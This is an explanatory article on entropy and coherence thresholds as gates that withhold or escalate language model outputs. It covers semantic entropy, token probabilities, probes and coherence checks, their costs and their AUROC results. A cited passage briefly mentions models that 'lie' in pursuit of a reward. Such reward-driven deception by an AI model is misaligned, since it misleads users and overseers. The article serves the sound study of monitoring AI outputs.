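# Entropy and coherence thresholds as safety gates for AI outputs: what they capture and what they miss

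## What is an entropy or coherence gate, and what is it asked to do?

An entropy or coherence gate is a filter on a language model's output. It computes a score for each output and compares the score with a threshold. If the output passes, the user gets it. Otherwise, the system withholds it, looks for evidence, or sends it to a person. An entropy gate measures how uncertain the model is, using the probabilities the model assigns to words or answers. A coherence gate measures how well several answers, or several statements within one answer, agree with each other.

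Entropy and coherence scores are attractive because they don't require a list of true facts to check against, so a gate can score questions that nobody has looked up. But because the scores use no facts from outside the model, an output can get a perfect score and still be false or dangerous.

### Why one prompt can give several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then one token is drawn according to those probabilities and added to the text. This drawing is called sampling. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example from banking. After the words "The Bank of Canada is expected to", a model might assign probabilities of 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". Over ten runs, one would expect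 about six forecasts of a rise and three of a cut. Later probabilities depend on the tokens already drawn, so one different word early on can lead to a different paragraph.

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At temperature zero the sampler always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt often still gives different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large open model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because the order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is processing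 together, and a different order gives different rounding. When the company substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Identical answers at temperature zero are not evidence of confidence, because a model split 51/49 between two answers would also repeat the same one 1,000 times. A gate that scores agreement between answers therefore needs samples drawn at a higher temperature. The score may also vary between runs, so an output close to the threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of graphics processors, can alter a model's responses, most of all in models that write out long reasoning, where a small early difference grows.

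### Entropy

Entropy expresses how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

In words: multiply each probability by its logarithm, add the results, and change the sign. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. If it gives each a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. If it gives one 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If one answer has the whole probability, the entropy is zero. The Bank of Canada example comes to about 1.3 bits, against a maximum of about 1.6 for three options. (Pesaranghader and Li use natural logarithms, which make it 0.90.)

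Entropy does not depend on which outcome is true, so a model that puts 99% on one answer has an entropy of 0.08 bits whether that answer is right or wrong. Pesaranghader and Li state that entropy measures fail completely when a model makes a confident error, meaning that it gives the same incorrect output with high certainty.

The outcomes in the formula can be tokens, which gives token entropy, or whole meanings, which gives semantic entropy. Semantic entropy counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one outcome. Coherence scores measure agreement more directly. In another of Pesaranghader and Li's examples, a model gives a company's second-quarter profit as $3.7 billion, then as $4.1 billion when the question is slightly reworded. At least one figure must be wrong. A program can detect this without access to the company's accounts, but it would detect nothing if the model gave the same wrong figure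 both times.

### From score to decision

A program computes a score from the model's output and compares it with a threshold, which the operator has normally chosen beforehand using questions with known answers. Some scores also require several more answers to the same question, which the user never sees. If the score fails the check, the system can refuse to answer, show the answer with a warning, search a database and try again with the retrieved text, send the case to a human reviewer, or ask the user for the missing detail. Sending a third of all cases to a doctor costs much more than running a database search for a third of them.

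*When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about images, uses a gate of this kind. In one test set, POPE, the model must say whether a given object is in the picture. Without a gate, the model was right 87.4% of the time. When the gate withheld the 20% of answers with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest rose to 94.1%, and when it withheld the top 37%, accuracy rose to 96.7%. These gains don't account for the correct answers that were withheld. By arithmetic from those figures, the stricter gate withheld about 10 wrong answers and about 27 right ones per 100 questions.

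### Counting a gate's mistakes

To illustrate the standard measures, suppose a model answers 100 questions, 75 of them correctly, and a gate releases 70 of the answers.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 63 | 7 (missed errors) | 70 |
| Withheld | 12 (false alarms) | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Coverage is the share of outputs that the gate releases, here 70%. The accepted-error rate, which much of the literature calls selective risk, is the share of released outputs that are wrong. Here it is 7 out of 70, or 10%, compared with 25% without the gate. A stricter threshold would normally reduce the 7 missed errors but add to the 12 false alarms, so coverage and the accepted-error rate need to be read together.

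The accepted-error rate also depends on how hard the questions are. The gate in the table stops 72% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. If those proportions held on harder questions, half of which the model gets wrong, the gate would release 42 right answers and 14 wrong ones per 100 questions, an accepted-error rate of 25%. On easy questions, with only 5 errors per 100, the rate would be under 2%. An operator who measures a 10% accepted-error rate in a test and expects the same rate in use is assuming that the questions will be about as hard.

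AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the score itself, apart from any one threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every wrong answer has a more suspicious score than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Values near 0.5 do occur in practice. In *When Thinking Hurts*, the entropy of the final answer had an AUROC of 0.492 for a version of the model that reasons at length before it answers. A gate built on the reasoning itself did better, raising accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% at 62.7% coverage. Much of that rise may come from how unanswered questions were counted, though. The reasoning model had already declined to answer 22.1% of the questions, which counted as wrong in the 71.0%, and it was right on 91.1%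 of those it did answer.

Calibration is a separate property. A score is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of answers with 80% confidence are correct. A score that gives every right answer in the table a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because a quarter of the answers are wrong. A score of 0.75 for every answer is perfectly calibrated on these 100 questions but useless for a gate, because it gives no reason to withhold one answer rather than another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists calibration, ranking and formal guarantees as separate tests of a method. Raw entropy can't be tested for calibration because a value such as 1.3 bits is not a probability. It must first be converted into one using answers already known to be right or wrong.

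### False statements, harmful texts and damaging actions

All of this assumes that the gate should stop wrong answers, but an operator may also want it to stop harmful text and damaging actions. Harmful text, such as working instructions for making a poison, can be entirely true. Damaging actions can occur with AI agents, which are models that can operate other software. An agent might delete a record or pay the wrong person, for example. One output can combine all three problems, but each can also occur alone.

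Researchers developed these scores to detect false statements, and the best-known one targets only some of them. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) aimed to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Their example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. Repeated sampling exposes this kind of error. They distinguish these errors from cases where a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically in its reasoning. For that reason, they write, the method "does not guarantee factuality".

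*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), a review of obstacles to using language models in medicine, describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate" in clinical workflows. This seems too strong for the evidence it cites, which is work by Farquhar and colleagues that tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, mathematical word problems and short biographies, but not in a clinical workflow. The review also reports a study of 100 emergency-department visits in which discharge summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, contained hallucinations in 42% of cases and left out clinically relevant information in 47%. A score that tests the statements in a summary can't detect what the summary leaves out. The paper does present the gate as one layer among several and describes human review as essential.

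"Safety" in that sentence refers to the danger of false medical claims, since the passage is about hallucinations. In that setting, catching false statements is much the same as protecting patients. The evidence doesn't support extending "safety gate" to cover requests for help with a weapon, as a reader from AI safety might.

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, covers abstention, the practice of having a model decline to answer. It treats the decision to decline as depending on three quantities between 0 and 1: how answerable the question is, how confident the model is in its response, and how well the question and response accord with human values, including safety, privacy and fairness. The system declines outright if any of the three is zero, so it declines when a response scores zero on values even if the model is completely confident. Wen, Yao and colleagues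 write that whether a query accords with human values, or is answerable at all, is "difficult to model in terms of model confidence".

The remark appears in the survey's introduction and draws on earlier work, so it is more a considered opinion than a finding. The survey also lists defences that alter a prompt slightly, compare the responses, and treat inconsistency as a sign of an attack, which suggests that agreement is somewhat informative about harm. But a gate for harmful text needs its own table of 100 cases, with a column headed "harmful" instead of "wrong". It also needs different measures, such as what Wen and colleagues call "attack success rate", the share of cases in which a model answers when it should have declined. We can't infer that rate from a good AUROC on trivia questions.

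The first difficulty in gating damaging actions is that most research on uncertainty in language models still centres on single questions with single answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with agents, which make costly bookings, modify databases and issue irreversible commands. Its running example is an agent that books flights. High uncertainty at the start of the conversation is no reason to stop the agent, because it can ask about dates and budget, and the answers reduce the uncertainty. The gate needs to act just before the agent finalises the reservation, since scoring the agent's closing message would be too late. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested three common families of scores on agents that use tools over several turns. It found the transfer from single answers "often useful but uneven"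 and recommends testing each method afresh on whole sequences of actions.

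## How are the scores computed?

The scores require different kinds of access to the model. The ones that take the least computation use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Others need only text, because they are computed by asking the model the same question several times or asking it about its own answer. Probes need the model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network while it processes a prompt. Only someone who runs the model can read those. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) calls access to output probabilities "gray-box" and access to text alone "black-box". The difference matters because some companies that sell access to a model return only the text.

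### Scores from token probabilities

Token entropy is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. The figures below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each token in an answer has its own entropy, but a gate needs a single number for the whole answer.

The negative log-likelihood is one such number. It uses only the probabilities of the tokens that ended up in the answer:

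NLL = −Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

Suppose a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.324, and its negative log-likelihood is 1.13 nats. A twenty-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.12 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.11 nats, so it looks more suspicious even though each token was likely. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this, giving averages of 0.28 for the short answer and 0.11 for the long one. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or 1.33 for the short answer and 1.11 for the long one. A perplexity of 1.33 means that the uncertainty at each token was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 1.33 equally likely tokens.

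Dividing by length is largely a convention. Farquhar and colleagues also do it, but they note that it has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success. Dividing by length in effect assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

Entropy can also be measured over whole answers instead of single tokens. An exact figure would need the probability of every possible answer, and there are far too many to list. Length-normalised entropy estimates it by sampling some answers and averaging their per-token negative log-likelihoods. With a single sample, the estimate is the average described two paragraphs above, so it ranks answers exactly as perplexity does, and an operator gains nothing by computing both. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for two models,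 in which perplexity and length-normalised entropy have the same AUROC, to three decimals, on all eight question sets, probably for this reason.

Averages have a weakness. In a sentence of thirty tokens with one invented date, the uncertainty may sit in one or two tokens, and the other tokens dilute it. Villani and colleagues therefore combine the average with the maximum. They first collect answers that a judge has marked as correct and pool the entropies of all their tokens. F(z) is the share of the pooled entropies that are no higher than z. The score for a new answer is

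CES = √(F(mean token entropy) × F(maximum token entropy))

If the answer's mean is higher than 80% of the pooled values and its maximum is higher than 99% of them, the score is 0.89. A second version needs no judge and pools the tokens of all the answers, which works if few answers are wrong. The maximum can catch a single doubtful token, but it also tends to rise with length because a longer answer has more chances of a high value. If token entropies are independent, as Villani and colleagues assume, the maximum of a correct twenty-token answer is higher than about 95% of the pooled values on average, which leaves little room for a wrong answer to score higher on this part. They also warn that the score loses power on answers of fewer than ten tokens.

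All of these scores depend on the preceding text. If a model reasons at length and then states its answer, the answer's tokens may have probabilities close to 1 because the reasoning has already determined it. A second run might have reached a different answer, and the first answer's token probabilities would not reflect that possibility.

### Which APIs return the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities. Customers of a commercial model can see only the probabilities returned by its API, the interface through which their programs send prompts. The API usually gives these as logarithms, called log-probabilities. It often returns them for only the few most likely tokens at each position, in which case token entropy can only be approximated.

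OpenAI's API provides log-probabilities for some models, but generally not for reasoning models. Villani and colleagues obtained them from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini, older models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that most GPT-5 series models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction dates back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, also lists log-probabilities as unsupported on reasoning models.

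GPT-5.1 is a partial exception. A user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the model returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the request also required the answer in a fixed data format. GPT-4.1 returned them with or without the fixed format. Automated pipelines often need a fixed format, so the missing log-probabilities could disable a gate that had worked in a simple test.

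These are users' reports about the GPT-5 generation, and OpenAI's newer models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says only that parameter support can differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. An operator should test the exact model and settings, and test again whenever the model changes.

The restrictions also affect scores that need only text. According to a user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, including temperature. An operator can still ask the same question ten times, but can't control how much the answers vary.

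### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy addresses a problem with counting each wording as a separate outcome. Suppose a model answers a question ten times and words each answer differently. Each wording then has a probability of one tenth, and the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten samples. The entropy is the same whether the answers all mean the same thing or all contradict each other.

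Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at a temperature of 1. At each step, they sample only from the 50 most probable tokens and, among these, roughly the ones that make up the top 90% of the probability. They sample the answer that the user would see separately, at a temperature of 0.1. The score therefore reflects the question more than the user's answer. If the ten samples disagree, the score is the same whether the user's answer matches most of them or none of them.

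Next, a program checks which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and the program treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. It judges entailment in the context of the question, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but does entail "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" Either a general language model or a smaller model trained for entailment can make these judgements. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for sentence-length answers because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

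The program groups two answers together only if each entails the other, since one answer can be more specific than another. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. Whether the day matters depends on why someone is asking, and the program has no information about that.

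The program then builds the groups, or clusters, one answer at a time. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to the cluster that matches, and starts a new cluster if none does. Ten answers require from 9 comparisons if they all agree to 45 if they all differ. Each comparison can take two entailment checks, so the total can reach 90 checks.

This procedure assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. The outputs of entailment models don't always follow this rule. Suppose the model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three answers end up in one cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) criticises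 this sensitivity to order and proposes a method in which each answer can belong partly to several clusters. The method measures the similarity of two answers by combining an entailment score with a comparison of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about. It then uses Rényi entropy, a generalisation of the usual formula with an adjustable setting for how much rare meanings count.

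The last step turns clusters into a number. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s that express it, and the semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

P(c) = Σ P(s), over the answers s in c

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The samples cover only some of the possible answers, so the program first rescales the cluster probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if the ten answers fall into clusters of 5, 3 and 2 with total probabilities of 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the semantic entropy is 0.73.

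If the API hides the probabilities, the discrete version of semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each cluster instead. For clusters of 5, 3 and 2:

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

The same ten answers score 2.30 by wording and 1.03 by meaning. If they all meant the same thing, they would score zero by meaning. The discrete version also removes the need to decide whether to divide by length. Farquhar and colleagues found the two versions perform similarly.

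### How many samples are enough?

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how a model's answers are distributed. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The true entropy is 0.33 nats. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that the second answer never appears in ten samples, in which case the discrete score is zero. The chance is 59% with five samples, and it takes 29 samples to bring it below 5%. Averaged over all possible sets of ten samples, the discrete score is about 0.27 nats, so it tends to be too low.

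Using few samples also makes the score coarse. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, use five samples, so the score can take only seven values, from full agreement to full disagreement: 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61. Thresholds of 0.51 and 0.66 therefore give identical results. Arana and colleagues argue that the score is informative mainly because it shows whether the samples disagree at all. If they are right, the coarseness does little harm, but operators have few useful thresholds to choose from.

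*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses a Bayesian estimator to get more out of each sample by allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet. The estimator starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and uses the samples to narrow it down. If five samples agree, simple counting gives an entropy of zero. With two possible meanings and a starting assumption that all splits between them are equally likely, the simplest version of the formula gives an expected entropy of 0.35 nats after five agreeing samples and 0.25 after ten.

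The full estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled answers. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of its different wordings sampled so far. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, the entropy is probably low, and one sample may be enough. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues estimate a distribution for it from 200 training questions. The program keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate is small enough, so hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

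Ciosek and colleagues tested their method on four question sets with three models of 3 to 24 billion parameters. On average, it needed 41% fewer samples than the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC, or roughly six instead of ten. They describe the answer probabilities as key to good results, so much of this saving would probably disappear with an API that hides those probabilities.

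### Votes and similarity scores

If answers are short and have a fixed form, a program can compare them directly, without an entailment model. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question several times, and the program extracts the final number or multiple-choice letter from each response and selects the most common one. Researchers first used this method to make answers more accurate, but the share of responses that give the selected answer can also serve as a confidence score.

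The top answer's share of the vote doesn't show how the other votes are split. With ten samples, the top answer has 50% of the vote whether the split is 5–5 or 5–1–1–1–1–1, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. Arana and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of the extracted answers. Their program first makes formats uniform, so that 26 and 26.00 count as one answer. In tasks where the model has to follow a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits, the extracted "answer" is whether the output follows the rule. But a program that can check the rule can check each output directly, so measuring agreement is unnecessary.

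For free text, one can compare whole responses. Li and colleagues describe a lexical score that adds up the word overlap between all pairs of samples, using the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The score takes little compute but is a poor guide to meaning. For example, "The target of sotorasib is KRAS G12C" and the same sentence with "G12D" share six of seven words, but only the first is correct.

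Another score in their overview treats the answers as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the similarity of their meanings. From the links one computes the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that shows how a network splits into groups. The score is

EigV = Σ max(0, 1 − λᵢ)

If the answers form clear groups with no links between them, the score is the number of groups. If the groups overlap, the score can fall between whole numbers, so nobody has to decide whether two answers are the same. But ten answers split 5, 3 and 2 get the same score of 3 as ten split 8, 1 and 1, even though entropy is much higher for the first split.

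SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) works on longer responses. It samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them. The score is low for sentences that the other responses support and high for sentences that they contradict. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a comparison of detection methods, uses a related score. It samples five responses, splits each into single claims, and measures agreement between two responses by dividing the number of claims they share by the total number of distinct claims in the two. If each makes four claims and they share three, the agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Leaving out a detail also lowers this score, so it partly measures how much the responses vary in what they mention.

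### Asking the model about its answer

A gate can also use the model's own judgment of whether its answer is right. In the simplest method, called stated confidence, the model writes a percentage or a word such as "likely" along with the answer. This uses a few more tokens and works with any API. But the percentage is generated text, so it can change from one run to the next.

P(True) uses a probability instead of a number written by the model. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues use for comparison, the model first samples several answers. It then receives a prompt with the question and these answers, and has to judge whether the most probable answer is "(a) True" or "(b) False". The score is the probability it gives to the token "a". The prompt also contains up to 20 other questions worked through with the correct verdicts, so this version needs questions with known answers.

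Listing the sampled answers in the prompt gives the model some of the information that semantic entropy uses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as using the examples to teach the model that widely varying answers are likely to be wrong. Unlike semantic entropy, P(True) rates one particular answer. When the API doesn't provide token probabilities, a program can ask the true-or-false question ten times and take the share of positive replies, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4.

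### Predicting semantic entropy from activations

Kossen and colleagues developed a substitute for semantic entropy that takes less compute because it needs only one answer. The idea is that the model's activations already contain information about how much its answers would vary. They train a small classifier, called a semantic entropy probe, to extract this information.

For each training question, the model writes one answer by taking the most probable token at every step, and its activations at one layer and one token position are saved as a list of numbers, h. The model then writes ten more answers, sampled at a temperature of 1, from which the discrete semantic entropy is computed. A threshold divides the entropy values into "high" and "low" so that the values in each group are as close as possible to that group's average. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.1, 1.4 and 1.5, the threshold would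 fall between 0.1 and 1.4.

The probe itself is a logistic regression, which gives each number in h a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best reproduce the labels. Once trained, the probe needs one set of activations and almost no additional computing. Kossen and colleagues tried taking the activations at the end of the answer and at the end of the question. The second option could let a gate reject a question before the model generates an answer.

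Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong for this training, because the labels come from the model's own behaviour. Kossen and colleagues argue that this also makes the task easier, since how much a model's answers vary is a property of the model, while their truth depends on facts outside it. However, using these labels limits what the probe can learn, because a confident error has low semantic entropy and so gets the same "low" label as a confident correct answer. The dividing line between "high" and "low" is also not based on an acceptable error rate, so the operator still has to set a threshold for the gate.

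### Coherence across questions and statements

Repeated sampling varies only the random draw, but a coherence score can also be based on answers to different wordings of the question. Farquhar and colleagues mention rephrasing as a possible extension of their method. The program would ask the question in several wordings, collect the answers, and cluster them as before.

Rewording the question can reveal uncertainty that repeating it misses. In the earlier example of a company's profit, the model might answer $3.7 billion all five times for one wording and $4.1 billion all five times for another. The entropy for each wording is then zero, but the entropy of all ten pooled answers is ln 2, or 0.69. The comparison is only fair if the wordings ask the same thing. If one leaves out the quarter or the currency, the model may be right to answer differently.

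Coherence can also apply to the statements within one text. A biography might say that a woman was born in 1950 and later that she was 30 in 1990. An entailment model can check for such contradictions because it labels a pair of sentences "entails", "contradicts" or "neutral". A text with 20 statements has 190 pairs to check. Checking every pair still misses contradictions that arise only when three statements are combined. For example, "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can't all be true, but any two of them can.

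A stricter test uses the rules of probability. Exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1. If a model, asked about each separately, gives the claim a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.5, the sum is 1.2, and the excess of 0.2 can serve as an incoherence score. In the classic betting argument for this rule, someone who accepted these numbers would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it is false, spending $1.20 for a guaranteed return of $1.

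Other rules work the same way. "She was born in Lyon" implies "she was born in France", so the first statement can't be more probable than the second. A claim that joins two statements with "and" can't be more probable than either of them. A program can generate related questions and get the probabilities from stated confidence or P(True). Kossen and colleagues mention work that uses follow-up questions about an answer to uncover inconsistencies.

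A violation proves that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not which one. In the example, the right probabilities could be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.5 and 0.5. Passing the test doesn't prove that the probabilities are right, since 0.99 for a false claim and 0.01 for its negation also add up to 1.

### Splitting long texts into claims

A single score for a whole paragraph isn't very useful, because the paragraph can contain ten true statements and one false one. Resampling each sentence wouldn't help either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a new version of a sentence in a biography might be about the person's family where the original was about their profession, so the score would measure uncertainty about what to mention next.

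A language model first splits the text into single factual claims. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer, without revealing the facts in it. The model that wrote the text then answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. Including the claim helps detect cases where the model understood a question differently from its intended meaning.

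To compare a short answer with a full claim, the program loosens the two-way test and counts them as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, the program also assigns the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

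They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, or about seven each. By their description, each claim takes two requests to produce the questions and 18 to answer them, so a biography of seven claims needs about 140 requests, plus the entailment checks.

A gate needs a rule for turning the list of scores into a decision. A claim whose answers never agree gets the maximum possible score, ln 4, or 1.39. If one claim out of twenty has this score and the rest have zero, the average is 0.07, and a gate that uses the average would probably release the text. Using the highest score in the text avoids this, but would withhold many long texts because of a single doubtful detail. Because each claim has its own score, the system could also mark or remove only the doubtful claims.

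### What the scores cost

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating an answer. The table shows the additional work each method requires in the version described above.

| Score | What it needs from the model | Additional work per output |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, negative log-likelihood, perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost none |
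| Semantic entropy | Text; token probabilities for the standard version | 10 answers and up to 90 entailment checks |
| Vote share or answer entropy | Text in a fixed form | About 5 answers |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | Several responses, and a check of every sentence against each |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens |
| P(True) | Text, ideally with token probabilities; questions with known answers | Several answers and 1 question, or 10 questions if probabilities are hidden |
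| Semantic entropy probe | Activations | Almost none, after training with about 11 answers per question |
| Claim-by-claim semantic entropy | Text | About 20 requests per claim, plus entailment checks |

The amount of compute a method uses doesn't by itself determine how long it takes. The ten answers for semantic entropy don't depend on each other, so a server can generate them at the same time. The claim-by-claim method has to generate the text, then the list of claims, then the questions, and then the answers, because each step uses the output of the one before.

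A system can use different scores for different inputs. Cherif tested a routing program that picks a cheaper or more expensive method for each input, and reports that it cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. His tests used models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

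## How well do the scores pick out wrong answers?

To test a score, researchers have a model answer questions with known answers, mark each response right or wrong, and measure how well the score separates the two groups, usually with the AUROC. The result depends on the score, the model, the questions and the marking method. For semantic entropy alone, published AUROCs range from below 0.5 to above 0.8.

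### An early verdict against entropy

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested entropy on Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They hypothesized that a model's samples should be nearly identical if it has learned the answer to a question, and should vary if it hasn't. For each question, they sampled 200 answers at a temperature of 1 and averaged their negative log-likelihoods. This gives an entropy over exact wordings, without grouping answers by meaning or dividing by length.

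On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, entropy was lower on average when the model was right. On the programming problems in HumanEval, the AUROC fell as the models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems, and they often solved the same problem in several correct ways. For example, one program might use a loop and another a built-in function. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models. They had more success with P(True), which improved with model size on most measures.

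Semantic entropy fixes only part of this problem, because it doesn't help when a question has several right answers with different meanings. The prompts that Kadavath and colleagues used include the example question "Name a celebrated civil rights leader." A model that alternates between Martin Luther King and Gandhi has high semantic entropy even though both answers are right.

### The 2024 test of semantic entropy

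Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three alternatives on five question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages), NQ-Open (real Google searches), BioASQ (life sciences) and SVAMP (elementary-school maths problems). Six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gave one-sentence answers to 400 questions from each set. The models had to answer without the relevant passages, because with them they made too few mistakes to study.

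Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer. A logistic regression trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer was right averaged 0.687, and did even worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. Farquhar and colleagues give no error bars for these averages, arguing that the numbers reflect the choice of models and questions more than the method. They put more weight on semantic entropy's consistent lead across question sets.

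The paper describes 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the test counts every wrong answer, including consistent errors that the method isn't meant to catch. It also argues that confabulations must be one of the main kinds of error, since the trained regression could have learned to spot other kinds and still did worse. This second argument is weaker because the regression had at most 400 training questions per set, and a better-trained classifier might have found more of the other errors.

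Farquhar and colleagues tested the claim-by-claim version for longer texts on a smaller set, the 150 claims in GPT-4's biographies, which they marked by hand as true or false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted P(True) and asking the model directly whether the claim was likely to be true. It also gave the best accuracy when the gate withheld up to 20% of the claims, but beyond that P(True) was slightly ahead. With so few claims, small differences could be due to chance. If a third of the claims were false, an AUROC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the claims were independent, and probably more because claims about the same person aren't.

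### What an AUROC of 0.79 means for a user

An AUROC of 0.79 means that a random wrong answer gets a riskier score than a random right one 79% of the time. It is not the share of wrong answers that a gate stops, which depends on the threshold and on how the scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld if the gate stops 80% of wrong ones | Wrong answers stopped if the gate withholds 10% of right ones |
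|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 18% |
| 0.69 | 56% | 28% |
| 0.79 | 38% | 44% |
| 0.90 | 17% | 70% |

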